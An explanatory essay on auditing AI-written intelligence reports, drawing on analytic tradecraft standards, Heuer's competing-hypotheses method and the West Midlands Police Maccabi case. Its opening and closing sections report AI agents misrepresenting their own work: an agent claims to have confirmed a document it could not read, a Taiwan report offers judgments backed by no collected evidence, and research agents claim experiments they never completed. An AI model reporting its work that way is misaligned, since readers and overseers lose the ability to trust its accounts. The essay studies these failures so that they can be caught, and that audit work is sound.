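# How to audit AI-written intelligence analyses that claim a rigorous method

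## What the reports claim and what would make the claims true

Intelligence analysis turns incomplete and sometimes deceptive information into written judgments for people who must act on them. On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in a speech that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also said that AI tools would help analysts draft key judgments, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

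News accounts disagree about how the CIA made that first report. Defense One wrote that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written "without human involvement". If an analyst picked the question, supplied the material and corrected the draft, Defense One's wording would be true and Semafor's false. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says humans would stay in the process, but this refers to the planned tools. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject or any record of how it was made, so an outside reader cannot tell which description is accurate.

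An AI report is an analysis written wholly or mainly by a language model or a team of model-driven agents. Many AI reports include statements that the system graded its sources, checked for bias and weighed competing hypotheses. Readers rely on these statements because they can seldom check the findings themselves. *AI and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making. A policymaker, for example, cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and has to trust the work of people who found out about them.

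That trust nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship on false intelligence in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the US military, that placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on the ship, which was in the Middle East. Armed personnel were preparing to board and planes were in the air before officials looked into how the report had been produced. An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The pressure to use such tools has not eased. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

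### How an agent produces a report

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a long, cited report with little human direction. It consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The user supplies a question and often some instructions on method. The model writes a search query, and the software runs it and returns a list of titles and short extracts. The model picks a few, and the software fetches those pages and adds their text, sometimes cut short, to the model's input. The model takes notes and searches again, repeating the loop until it writes the report or reaches a limit on time or cost. Some systems divide the job among several agents, and the agent that writes the report may then see only the others' summaries.

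The model acts in this loop only by producing text. When it writes a query in the expected form, the software runs a search, and the search happens regardless of what the model later writes about it. But when the model grades a source, an observer sees only "B2" written next to a title. The grade may summarize an assessment of the page, or it may just be the kind of text that tends to follow a title in documents of this type.

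Reports usually use the language of method because somebody asked for it. In *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?*, a writer of researched articles describes handing the research to an AI agent and discovering how many of his own rules he had never written down. He started from another writer's prompt, which turned the US intelligence community's analytic standards into instructions for a language model, and added features from eight scientific frameworks, most of them from medicine. His specification requires probability terms with numeric ranges, ratings for every source and a log of searches. He also distinguishes correctness from auditability. A conclusion is correct if it matches the evidence, and auditable if someone else can trace it back through the evidence to the sources. Instructions like his will reliably produce a document with ratings, but an auditor has to find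 out whether those ratings affected the analysis.

### Process claims and content claims

A content claim is a statement the report makes about the world, with or without a citation, such as "the ship left port on 3 May". A process claim is a statement about how the analysis was done, such as "we graded each source". Some sentences contain both. For example, "Three independent sources confirm the departure" is a content claim that the ship left and a process claim that someone checked where the three sources got their information.

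Content claims and process claims need different checks. A reader can check a content claim against the cited page or the world, but checking a process claim requires some trace of how the report was produced, even if its content is true. In one case from a public archive of AI research, an agent had to check whether the US directive on analytic standards defines nine tradecraft standards, which it does. The agent's summary, *ICD 203 Defines Nine Tradecraft Standards* (2026), rates the claim "almost certain" and calls it directly confirmed by official documentation, but then says that the run could not parse the full PDF and relied on secondary sources that quote it. The search log from that run, *ICD 203 tradecraft standards count and governing function* (2026), records ten results, three selected and seven rejected. It lists the same PDF first among the selected results and gives the reason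 that it is the directive itself. Anyone who had only the log would assume that the agent had read the PDF.

A process claim raises three questions: whether the agent recorded the step, whether it carried the step out, and whether the step affected the conclusion. In the archive case, the agent recorded that it had selected a primary source but failed to read all of it, and its answer was still correct.

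An honest check often leaves the conclusion unchanged, as when an analyst examines a source for bias and finds none. A step therefore counts as affecting the conclusion if a different result at that step would have changed the conclusion or the degree of confidence in it. Suppose a report rests on one witness and grades the witness as reliable. If the system would have written the same judgment with the same confidence after grading the witness as unreliable, the grade had no effect on the conclusion.

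### Source grades

A source grade rates a source's reliability, often with a separate rating of the information's credibility. The best-known scheme, the Admiralty system, grew out of British naval intelligence, and NATO forces still use it. It gives each item a letter for the source and a digit for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
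| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any digit. A trusted informant who passes on a wild rumour gets something like B5, and a habitual liar whose story other people confirm gets E1. F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the lowest grades on their scales.

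Each grade therefore implies something a reader can ask about. The letter depends on the source's track record and access, so a "B" for an obscure website implies that the system knew how the site had performed. Often the system will not have known this and should have given an F. The digit 1 implies at least one other source, which must be independent. *The Truth is Out There* warns that five articles all citing one study amount to a single data point.

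Neither scale covers relevance. The same essay adopts medicine's practice of scoring reliability and relevance separately and never averaging them. A participant's blog post, if true, might settle a question that a rigorous study barely addresses. A report can therefore grade its sources correctly and still rely on ones that have little to do with its conclusion.

### Directive 203 and its nine standards

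Many AI reports that claim a rigorous method refer to Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US rulebook for analysis. As McMahon (2024) recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, it goes back to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded with a 2004 law that called for proper analytic tradecraft, and the intelligence community wrote its standards to meet it. The current directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It sets nine tradecraft standards for an analytic product:

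1. It describes the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods.
2. It expresses and explains the uncertainty in its major judgments.
3. It separates underlying information from assumptions and judgments.
4. It analyses alternatives.
5. It is relevant to its customers and addresses implications.
6. It argues clearly and logically.
7. It explains how its judgments have changed or stayed consistent.
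8. It makes accurate judgments.
9. It uses visual information where that helps.

Some of these standards come with precise rules. The directive prescribes seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent); "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. A writer must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, because likelihood describes an event and confidence describes the basis for the judgment. Under the standard on alternatives, a product should identify plausible rival hypotheses and name indicators that would shift their likelihood.

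The directive requires products to implement the standards and exhibit them. A reviewer who has only the finished report can see only whether it exhibits them. Relying on this was tolerable for human analysts, because agencies also gave them training, supervisors and colleagues who saw the work being done. *IC Analytic Standards*, the community's public summary, describes further checks: the national office evaluates hundreds of finished products, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and interviews senior customers. A language model can very easily write a report that exhibits the standards, so exhibiting them is much weaker evidence that they were implemented. Tools that compare drafts with the standards are limited for the same reason.

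McMahon, a US government analyst, worked out what the third and fourth standards would require of a generative AI tool. The tool would have to cite source documents so that an analyst could recreate its findings, mark what it took directly from them, and separate facts from characterisations. His example is a surveillance report on an espionage suspect. The facts are that the driver ran stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. "Drove evasively" is an interpretation, and the tool should give the basis for it. The tool should also explain why it found an alternative hypothesis less persuasive. McMahon wants the explanation to reflect the process that actually generated the output, a requirement he takes from the US standards institute NIST. Language model researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" when it meets this requirement.

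### Assumptions and the two meanings of bias

A key assumptions check is a structured analytic technique, a set procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning explicit and less prone to bias. The analyst writes down the current judgment, lists everything that has to be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions, and asks why each one must be true and under what conditions it would fail. Some assumptions hold up, some need a caveat, and some have no support. Directive 203 covers part of this result. Under it, a product should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a gap in the information, and explain what follows for the judgment if the assumption is wrong. A report can meet this requirement on paper by listing harmless assumptions, such as "the sources are broadly accurate", but the assumptions worth finding are those that would overturn the conclusion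 if they failed.

"Bias detection" has two meanings, and AI reports tend to switch between them without saying so. The first is detecting bias in the sources. Under Directive 203, a product should describe a source's motivation and possible bias. *The Truth is Out There* divides bias into parts that can be checked: missing data, slanted measurement, selective reporting, and who paid for the work. A reader can check the report's verdict against the source and dispute it.

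The other meaning is bias in the analyst's own reasoning, which the directive requires analysts to reveal and mitigate with techniques and practical mechanisms. Five of the fourteen chapters in the CIA's 1999 edition of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* deal with cognitive biases, including biases in evaluating evidence, perceiving cause and effect and estimating probabilities. Rating twenty sources for funding bias does not reduce a system's own tendency to favour the first answer it found. A reader cannot verify a sentence such as "we checked for confirmation bias" by opening a document, but can look for a procedure that would have worked against the bias whether or not anyone noticed it.

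### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known procedure of that kind is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against several hypotheses and favours the one that the evidence contradicts least. Richards Heuer devised it for CIA analysts and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for internal use between 1978 and 1986. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains what the technique requires, but experiments are needed to show whether it improves judgment.

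Heuer criticizes a habit he calls satisficing, in which an analyst picks the most likely answer by intuition, finds that the evidence supports it and stops. But most of the evidence would also support other answers.

In step 1, a group of people with different perspectives lists the hypotheses. They keep unproven hypotheses and may drop one only if positive evidence has disproved it. The standard example of an unproven hypothesis to keep is deception by an adversary, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence. In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and any conspicuous absences. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should expect to see if it were true.

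In step 3, the analyst builds a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then fills it in row by row, judging whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. This shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares a non-diagnostic item to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor very little help in working out which illness it is. In step 4, the analyst rewords or adds hypotheses and moves rows with no diagnostic value to a separate list.

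In step 5, the analyst reads the matrix by column and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the likeliest. The number of consistent items matters little, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a hypothesis. In step 6, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items and considers what would follow if those were wrong or misleading. In step 7, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and in step 8 names future events that would show things taking a different course.

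Heuer values the finished matrix as an audit trail but insists that it does not make the decision. If analysts disagree with the result, Heuer says, they must have left out a factor that matters to them and should go back and add it. That is reasonable advice for someone thinking a problem through, but it lets the analyst revise the matrix or the conclusion until the two agree. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the matrix led to the conclusion. A language model can also settle on an answer first and write a matching matrix afterwards.

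### A small matrix with numbers

Heuer suggests that, instead of a plus or a minus, the analyst can enter in each cell the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis is true. In an invented example, a cargo ship's position transmitter goes silent for six days. The crew may have switched it off to transfer cargo in secret or to hide from pirates, or it may have broken. The letters mark evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with a hypothesis, and the numbers are made up.

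| Evidence | Secret transfer | Broken transmitter | Hiding from pirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's company sits in a tax haven | C, 0.6 | C, 0.6 | C, 0.6 |
| The owner blames a fault | C, 0.8 | C, 0.8 | I, 0.2 |
| Satellite images show the ship riding higher afterwards | C, 0.6 | I, 0.1 | I, 0.1 |
| A workshop at the next port billed for a new transmitter | I, 0.1 | C, 0.5 | I, 0.1 |

Bayes' rule states how an item of evidence $E$ should change the odds between two hypotheses:

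$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the tax haven, it is 0.6 divided by 0.6, or 1, for any two hypotheses, so the odds don't change. In this example, companies of that sort own most ships in the trade, including the honest ones, so the fact isn't incriminating, even though it sounds that way. For the satellite images, the ratio of a secret transfer to a broken transmitter is 6. The owner's excuse favors each of the other two hypotheses over piracy by four to one, but it doesn't help to choose between those two. An item can therefore be diagnostic for only some pairs of hypotheses.

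Multiplying down each column gives 0.0288, 0.0240 and 0.0012. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, dividing each product by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 53 per cent for a secret transfer, 44 per cent for a broken transmitter and 2 per cent for pirates. Removing the tax haven row does not change these percentages. Adding ten more rows like it would not change them either, though the matrix would look far more thorough.

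Counting inconsistencies, as in step 5, leaves the secret transfer and the broken transmitter tied at one each. The probabilities only slightly favour the secret transfer, at 53 per cent, which is a "roughly even chance" on Directive 203's scale. A report that called a secret transfer "likely" would overstate what its own matrix supports.

At step 6, the example's conclusion proves fragile. Without the satellite images, the probability of a secret transfer drops to 16 per cent and that of a broken transmitter rises to 80. Keeping the images but lowering just one cell, the chance of seeing them after a secret transfer, from 0.6 to 0.3 also puts the broken transmitter ahead, at 61 per cent. Multiplying rows assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis. If a newspaper article repeats the satellite company's finding and the analyst enters it as a fifth row with the same numbers,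 the secret transfer rises from 53 to 87 per cent, although the article adds no new information. The numbers in the cells are judgments, so a system that was aiming for a particular answer, or had drifted towards one, could reach it through adjustments that each look innocent.

### What each kind of material can show

A reader who has only the finished report can check its content claims against the cited pages and look for contradictions, such as a promise to grade every source followed by grades for only half of them. A contradiction can refute a process claim, but finding none doesn't confirm it, because the claim is the only evidence that the step took place.

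Working papers are the matrices, source scorecards and search notes that a system writes to show its method. They show only that the system recorded a step, because the model that wrote the report also wrote them, possibly after writing the report. Their details can still make it more or less believable that the step took place. It is more believable if the reasons given refer to particular passages in a source, and less believable if a scorecard gives every source the same grade or if almost every row of a matrix fits every hypothesis.

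The run log is the software's record of what the agent searched, opened and received. It is better evidence than the report's own account because the model does not write it afterward. If the log contains no request for a page, the agent did not read that page during the run, even if the report claims it did. Time stamps can show whether the matrix came before or after the conclusion. A log that includes a page's text shows that the model received the text, but not how the model used it. Many published reports come without a log.

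To find out whether a source or its grade affects the conclusion, the auditor has to run the system again. Repeating the same question unchanged shows how much the grades and the conclusion vary by chance. The auditor can then change one thing, such as removing a key source or reversing its grade, and see whether the conclusion changes by more than that. If three in ten unchanged runs already reach a different verdict, a different verdict from one altered run is very weak evidence that the change mattered. Runs that agree can still be wrong, since the same model with the same search engine can make the same mistake every time.

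## A British police report with an invented football match

In January 2026, British inspectors published an audit of an intelligence report by West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham. Unlike most readers of such reports, the inspectors obtained the documents behind it, questioned officers who had worked on it, and asked the foreign police it relied on what they had actually said. Officers prepared the report, so it is not AI-written, but some of its material came from Microsoft Copilot, a search tool that uses AI.

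The report dealt with supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group, in which the city council, the police and other bodies discuss an event's risks, had to advise whether the visiting fans could attend. The police force at first planned to let them in. It changed its position after an online meeting on 1 October with Dutch police commanders, who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. According to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026), the force said Dutch police had described the Maccabi fans as perpetrators of the violence, not its victims. Dutch police strongly dispute this.

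The force then presented its evidence to the safety group four times. Its "gold" commander, who sets the strategy for an operation, wrote the letter of 10 October. The "silver" commander, who turns the strategy into a plan, prepared the written report.

| October 2025 | What the force provided | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Oral briefing | Materially accurate, apart from a colleague's figure for burned flags |
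| 10 | Letter to the group's chair | Inaccurate and unbalanced statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 | Oral briefing, after which the group decided to exclude the fans | No repeat of the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 | Written report | Repeats of the letter's inaccuracies, and new ones |

The written report came eight days after the group first decided to exclude the fans. That decision had drawn heavy public criticism, and the chair had asked the force to set out its evidence in writing for what was meant to be a completely fresh review.

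### Tracing claims to their sources

Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reported the results in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and described his views as preliminary. His team received about 200 documents from the force, the city council, national policing bodies and police in the Netherlands. They interviewed 20 people, including the chief constable, several of the commanders who planned for the match, and the Dutch commanders. They also reviewed recordings of the safety group's meetings on 7 and 16 October and of four of the force's planning meetings.

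Inspectors could use this material to compare a sentence in the written report with the force's record of the Dutch briefing, the Dutch commanders' memory of it, and official Dutch reports on the disorder. They could also compare the sentence with what the force had told the safety group earlier, to see roughly when an error first appeared. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies as examples.

The report put the police operation in Amsterdam at 5,000 officers over several days. The force's own records of the Dutch briefing gave about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only as a figure for an Israeli national team match in Paris. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), from a separate parliamentary inquiry, adds that the force's letter of 10 October still gave 2,000, so the figure more than doubled in two weeks. Craig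 Guildford, then the chief constable, later told the committee that 5,000 was a "professional assumption". It may well have come from the Paris figure, though Cooke does not say so. The audit could rule out 5,000 but could not settle whether the Dutch had said 1,200 or 2,000 at the briefing.

The report of 24 October also described Maccabi fans "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told inspectors about one person who went into a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The official Dutch reports, which the force had studied, confirm this. The letter of 10 October had said only that "people were thrown into the river", without specifying who threw whom.

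This error is worse than an exaggeration because it reverses what the evidence supports. Suppose an analyst is weighing whether the visiting fans are mainly a danger to others or mainly a target. The real incident favours the view that they are a target. If it does so by three to one, and the reversed version favours the view that they are a danger by three to one, the error shifts the odds by a factor of nine. Omitting the incident would shift them by a factor of only three.

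The written report described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but inspectors found only a single report of an assault on one driver. People had attacked and damaged other taxis, but it was unclear whether anyone was inside. Counts of the flag incidents differ. Dutch police told Cooke's team that one Palestinian flag had been pulled down, official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags, and the committee counted two reports of flags being torn down. These differences are small compared with the written report's claim that 500 to 600 fans tore flags down, but they show that an auditor's corrections also depend on what the auditor counts.

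The police report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United, a London club, on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Someone at the force told inspectors that the sentence came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Officers would have found the error if they had checked a fixture list or asked the London police about the match, which, if it had happened, would have been good evidence of how Maccabi's fans behaved in Britain. Cooke notes that the force seems to have consulted no foreign police except the Dutch, although Maccabi had played in other European countries more recently.

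### What the force said about its method

On 1 December 2025, Guildford told the committee that the decision rested on "a very careful assessment" of information and intelligence. Nobody can check a claim that vague until they break it into specific steps. Cooke's team asked whether the material had passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure and found that some of it had not. The commander responsible for intelligence on the operation had not helped prepare the written report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

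The force's record of the Dutch meeting was also poor. Nobody recorded the call. The officer who attended took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Inspectors read the email, but other documents and interviewees' accounts differed from one another, and they could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The email has the same weakness as an AI system's working papers, because the person whose account was in question wrote it. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) found that poor record keeping was a common cause of weaknesses across the force, though the auditors did not examine this operation.

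Guildford told the committee that he trusted the officer's account and suggested that politicians had pressed Dutch police to change theirs. The committee had two documents that help test this suggestion, a November 2024 letter from the mayor of Amsterdam and a May 2025 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate. Both broadly agree with the Dutch police that some Maccabi fans caused disorder at first and some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. Both were written before the dispute in Birmingham, so political pressure over that dispute cannot explain their contents.

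The force's statements about AI were more specific and turned out to be false. On 1 December, Guildford attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January, he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI tools to prepare the report. He corrected this in a letter to the committee on 12 January, saying he had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to the inspection. He apologised and said his earlier answers had been honest and based on advice he had received.

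The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told him about it at first. But people within the force had disclosed it by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for failing to find out after it had asked him directly five weeks earlier. His denial therefore showed what he believed about a search he had not been present for. Inspectors learned the truth by asking somebody closer to the work.

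The force also claimed to have consulted people it had not. It told the safety group on 7 October that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match, and the written report repeated the claim. But the force had spoken to the Community Security Trust, whose representative had warned that he did not speak for the local community. It did not consult local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban. Its community impact assessment recorded synagogue leaders' worries without noting that it had heard them indirectly. On 1 December, an assistant chief constable, O'Hara, told the committee that the force had consulted local Jewish people and that they favoured the ban. He later apologised and said he had misspoken while answering a multi-part question.

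### Errors from AI and errors from people

The letter attributes only one of Cooke's eight examples, the West Ham match, to Copilot. But the committee says, based on confidential evidence, that some of the key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query and that an AI search supplied part of the letter of 10 October. It does not say which sentences. The claim about the river might have come from Copilot, from a misunderstanding at the Dutch meeting or from a careless reading of the Dutch reports. Comparing a saved copy of the query and its answer with drafts of the letter could settle the question.

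The figure of 5,000 officers more clearly came from a person, since Guildford called it an assumption. Another claim was that more than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces. Cooke says this claim conflated several sources and that the report wrongly presented it as fact. Either a person or a language model could make that mistake, and Cooke does not say in the letter which did.

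Some claims also grew firmer as officers repeated them. The written report said that 500 to 600 fans were "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities". Cooke found evidence that fans had targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities, most of which lie outside the city centre, where the disorder took place. In a letter to the committee on 21 November, O'Hara dropped "apparently" and wrote that the fans had "deliberately targeted" Muslim communities. Ordinary redrafting is enough to explain the omission.

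Even if AI produced a false sentence, people still had to copy it into a report, approve it and repeat it. The committee found that senior officers had given the safety group and the committee itself inaccurate material from the Copilot query. The force also held official Dutch reports that contradicted the river claim, whether or not AI produced it. An auditor who blames only the AI will miss the checks that should have caught the error.

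### The evidence for confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and too readily accept evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. He inferred this from the errors and omissions, which tended to favour one side, and did not need anyone at the force to admit to the bias.

Seven of his eight examples make either the disorder or the fans look worse than the evidence supports. The eighth, the West Ham match, says nothing about how anyone behaved. If each of the seven errors had been equally likely to lean either way, and they were independent, the chance of all seven making things look worse would be

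$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{128},$$

or less than 1 per cent. But four of the seven describe the alleged acts of the same 500 to 600 fans, and may share a source. Counting those four as one error leaves four errors in all and raises the chance to one in sixteen, about 6 per cent. Cooke also chose which inaccuracies to list. The pattern still suggests a lean, although a count of this kind cannot distinguish bias among officers from a single slanted source that they all copied.

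The force's handling of contrary evidence is more revealing, because a slanted source could explain the first errors but not why officers left contrary material unused. The force had studied Dutch reports that contradicted its account but wrote the account anyway. It heard many objections to the match from Muslim and other local groups but did not ask local Jewish people, who might have seen the fans differently. It also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the evidence it gave the safety group focused heavily on the danger from the visitors.

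Cooke found that the force's early plans reflected a genuine wish to accommodate the fans, so any bias probably took hold after the Dutch meeting. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation or that individual officers acted with malign intent. The committee agreed with his finding of confirmation bias but said it was difficult to pinpoint why the false account had taken hold.

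### Whether the errors changed the decision

In an August 2026 update, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against police in England and Wales, wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. But the safety group had already decided on the ban on 16 October, so the briefing can at most have helped the group to keep it when it reconsidered.

The errors in the earlier letter could have influenced the first decision. The oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat them, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when recommending the ban. The committee calls the force's view of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point" in the force's change of position. Dutch police agreed that they had told the force they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, and the force gave this remark great weight. The Dutch police explained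 to the committee that they had been referring to the confrontation between the fans and local people, not just the fans' behaviour.

There were also real grounds for concern. The committee accepted that the match was high-risk, and the recording of the 16 October meeting shows that the group considered wider protest as well as the fans' behaviour. An accurate account of Amsterdam might have led to the same ban, or to an alternative such as keeping the visiting fans apart from home supporters and residents. Inspectors could not rerun the decision without the errors. Although the West Ham match became the best-known error in the report, removing it alone would probably not have changed the decision.

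### The peer review

After the decision of 16 October, West Midlands Police asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to peer-review its intelligence and decision-making. The unit dated its review 21 October, three days before the safety group received the written report, so the review could not have caught errors that first appeared in that report, such as the figure of 5,000 officers.

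The letter of 10 October, with its claims about the river and about Muslim communities, was already eleven days old. Neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's discussion of the force's intelligence says whether the reviewers checked those claims against Dutch sources. The committee draws on the review for other facts, including the "tipping point" and the threats against Maccabi fans in Birmingham. Those threats helped the committee show that the force had later played down the danger from local people. Whether or not the reviewers caught any errors, the review was useful to a later auditor as a dated record of what the force knew.

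Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, told the committee on 20 November that he had read the review along with information about Amsterdam, and he raised no concerns about what he had received. A few days later, the *Sunday Times*, which had obtained a copy of the written report and asked Dutch police about it, reported that they did not recognise parts of it. UK Parliament's *Football Policing* records that the committee published the peer review on 6 January 2026, the day Guildford again denied that the force had used AI.

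### Later findings

The home secretary said on 14 January that she had no confidence in Guildford, and he stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The acting chief constable apologised to members of the Jewish community.

By August, the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. It saw an indication that a staff member, a senior officer and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, and it was investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the written report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to make sure it was scrutinised enough. The IOPC had not yet decided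 whether anyone had a case to answer.

The inspectorate published its final report in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) says the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. It also recommended that members of safety groups declare where they have used AI and have a person verify its output. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban would have kept the invented West Ham match out of the police report, but it would not have stopped an officer from presenting an assumption about 5,000 police as a fact.

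## Agents' reports compared with their run logs

An auditor of an AI report may have the run log and can compare it with the claims in the report, whereas the inspectors in Birmingham had no recording of the Dutch briefing. Several people made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, for an intelligence report, scientific papers and reviews of files, and found large discrepancies.

### A team of agents with a question about Taiwan

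In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (2026), Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes a blog on cyber defence, describes a weekend project to automate structured analytic techniques. These techniques normally need a group of trained people, and private companies rarely have the time. Dimyanoglu built a team of AI agents with six roles.

| Role | Task | Safeguard in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder interviewer | Asks what the customer needs to know and why, then writes a main question and sub-questions | Asks which decisions the answer will inform |
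| Collection planner | Matches the sub-questions to a database of sources with trust scores | Uses varied sources and hides the main question from the collector |
| Collector | Looks up the sources and returns anything that may be relevant | Copies text verbatim and flags results from the open web as unverified |
| Analysis coordinator | Chooses the analytic techniques and passes information between agents | Gives each technique to a separate agent |
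| Analysts | Carry out the techniques | Send requests back to collection when they find gaps |
| Reporter | Writes the report for its audience | Takes a clear position but includes alternatives |

The analysts had ten steps to work through. They began by listing a broad range of scenarios, and the later steps were to try to refute scenarios, weigh the evidence and check assumptions. Much of this resembles Heuer's procedure. Hiding the main question from the collector was a sensible addition, because a collector that doesn't know which answer the analysis is leading to can't look for evidence to support it.

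Dimyanoglu asked the team of agents what cyber operations to expect if China moved against Taiwan, and it produced a report that named actors and targets. He then went through the session logs stage by stage and found that the sub-questions overlapped. Two versions of one question tend to bring back the same material, which an analyst can mistake for corroboration. The collector was not really blind to the question either. Hiding a question does little good if the search instructions reveal it, as a request for past Chinese attacks on Taiwanese ports would.

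The most serious problem was that the collected material contained nothing about China or Taiwan, so it gave the analysts no evidence on the subject to weigh. The analysts could go back for more material, but the gap remained when the reporter wrote its report. The actors and targets in the report must therefore have come from somewhere else, most likely from the model's training. They could still be correct, since a model trained on years of public reporting about Chinese hacking may well name the right groups. But a reader would have assumed they came from vetted sources and ten steps of analysis, and nobody could trace them back to a source.

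### Instructions and constraints

Two of the safeguards, the trust scores and the verbatim copying, were instructions in a prompt, which the model usually follows, rather than constraints, which the software enforces whatever the model writes.

The AI analysts saw a trust score, such as 0.9, only as text next to a passage. A model may take the score into account, but the software doesn't force it to. The software could enforce the score by blocking any judgment that rests only on sources below a set threshold. It doesn't enforce exact quotation either. A language model generates a quotation the same way it generates any other text, so it can shorten or reword a passage while presenting it as exact. The software could keep the fetched page and reject any quotation that doesn't match it character for character.

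Even with perfect enforcement, the collector's passages could all have been genuine, from highly rated sources, and irrelevant to Taiwan. The team also needed a check on relevance, which is harder to reduce to a rule.

Dimyanoglu acknowledges that he tried one question, with a small model and untuned prompts. A stronger model might have detected that the material was off the subject, so the "Apparently Not" in his title is a stronger conclusion than his evidence supports. His test does show that a team with sensible roles can produce a finished report without any relevant evidence, but not how often that happens or whether better models avoid it.

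### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Auditors can run a larger test on scientific papers by AI agents, because the results are mostly numbers they can look up in the agents' files. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents fifteen open research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, each agent ran its own experiments and submitted a paper with its code and records. An AI judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, many in more than one way. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

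The total depends partly on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. They mainly wanted to know what kind of failures these were. If a number in a paper has no support, the agent may have invented it, or it may have attached a real result from its files to the wrong experiment, which they call misattribution.

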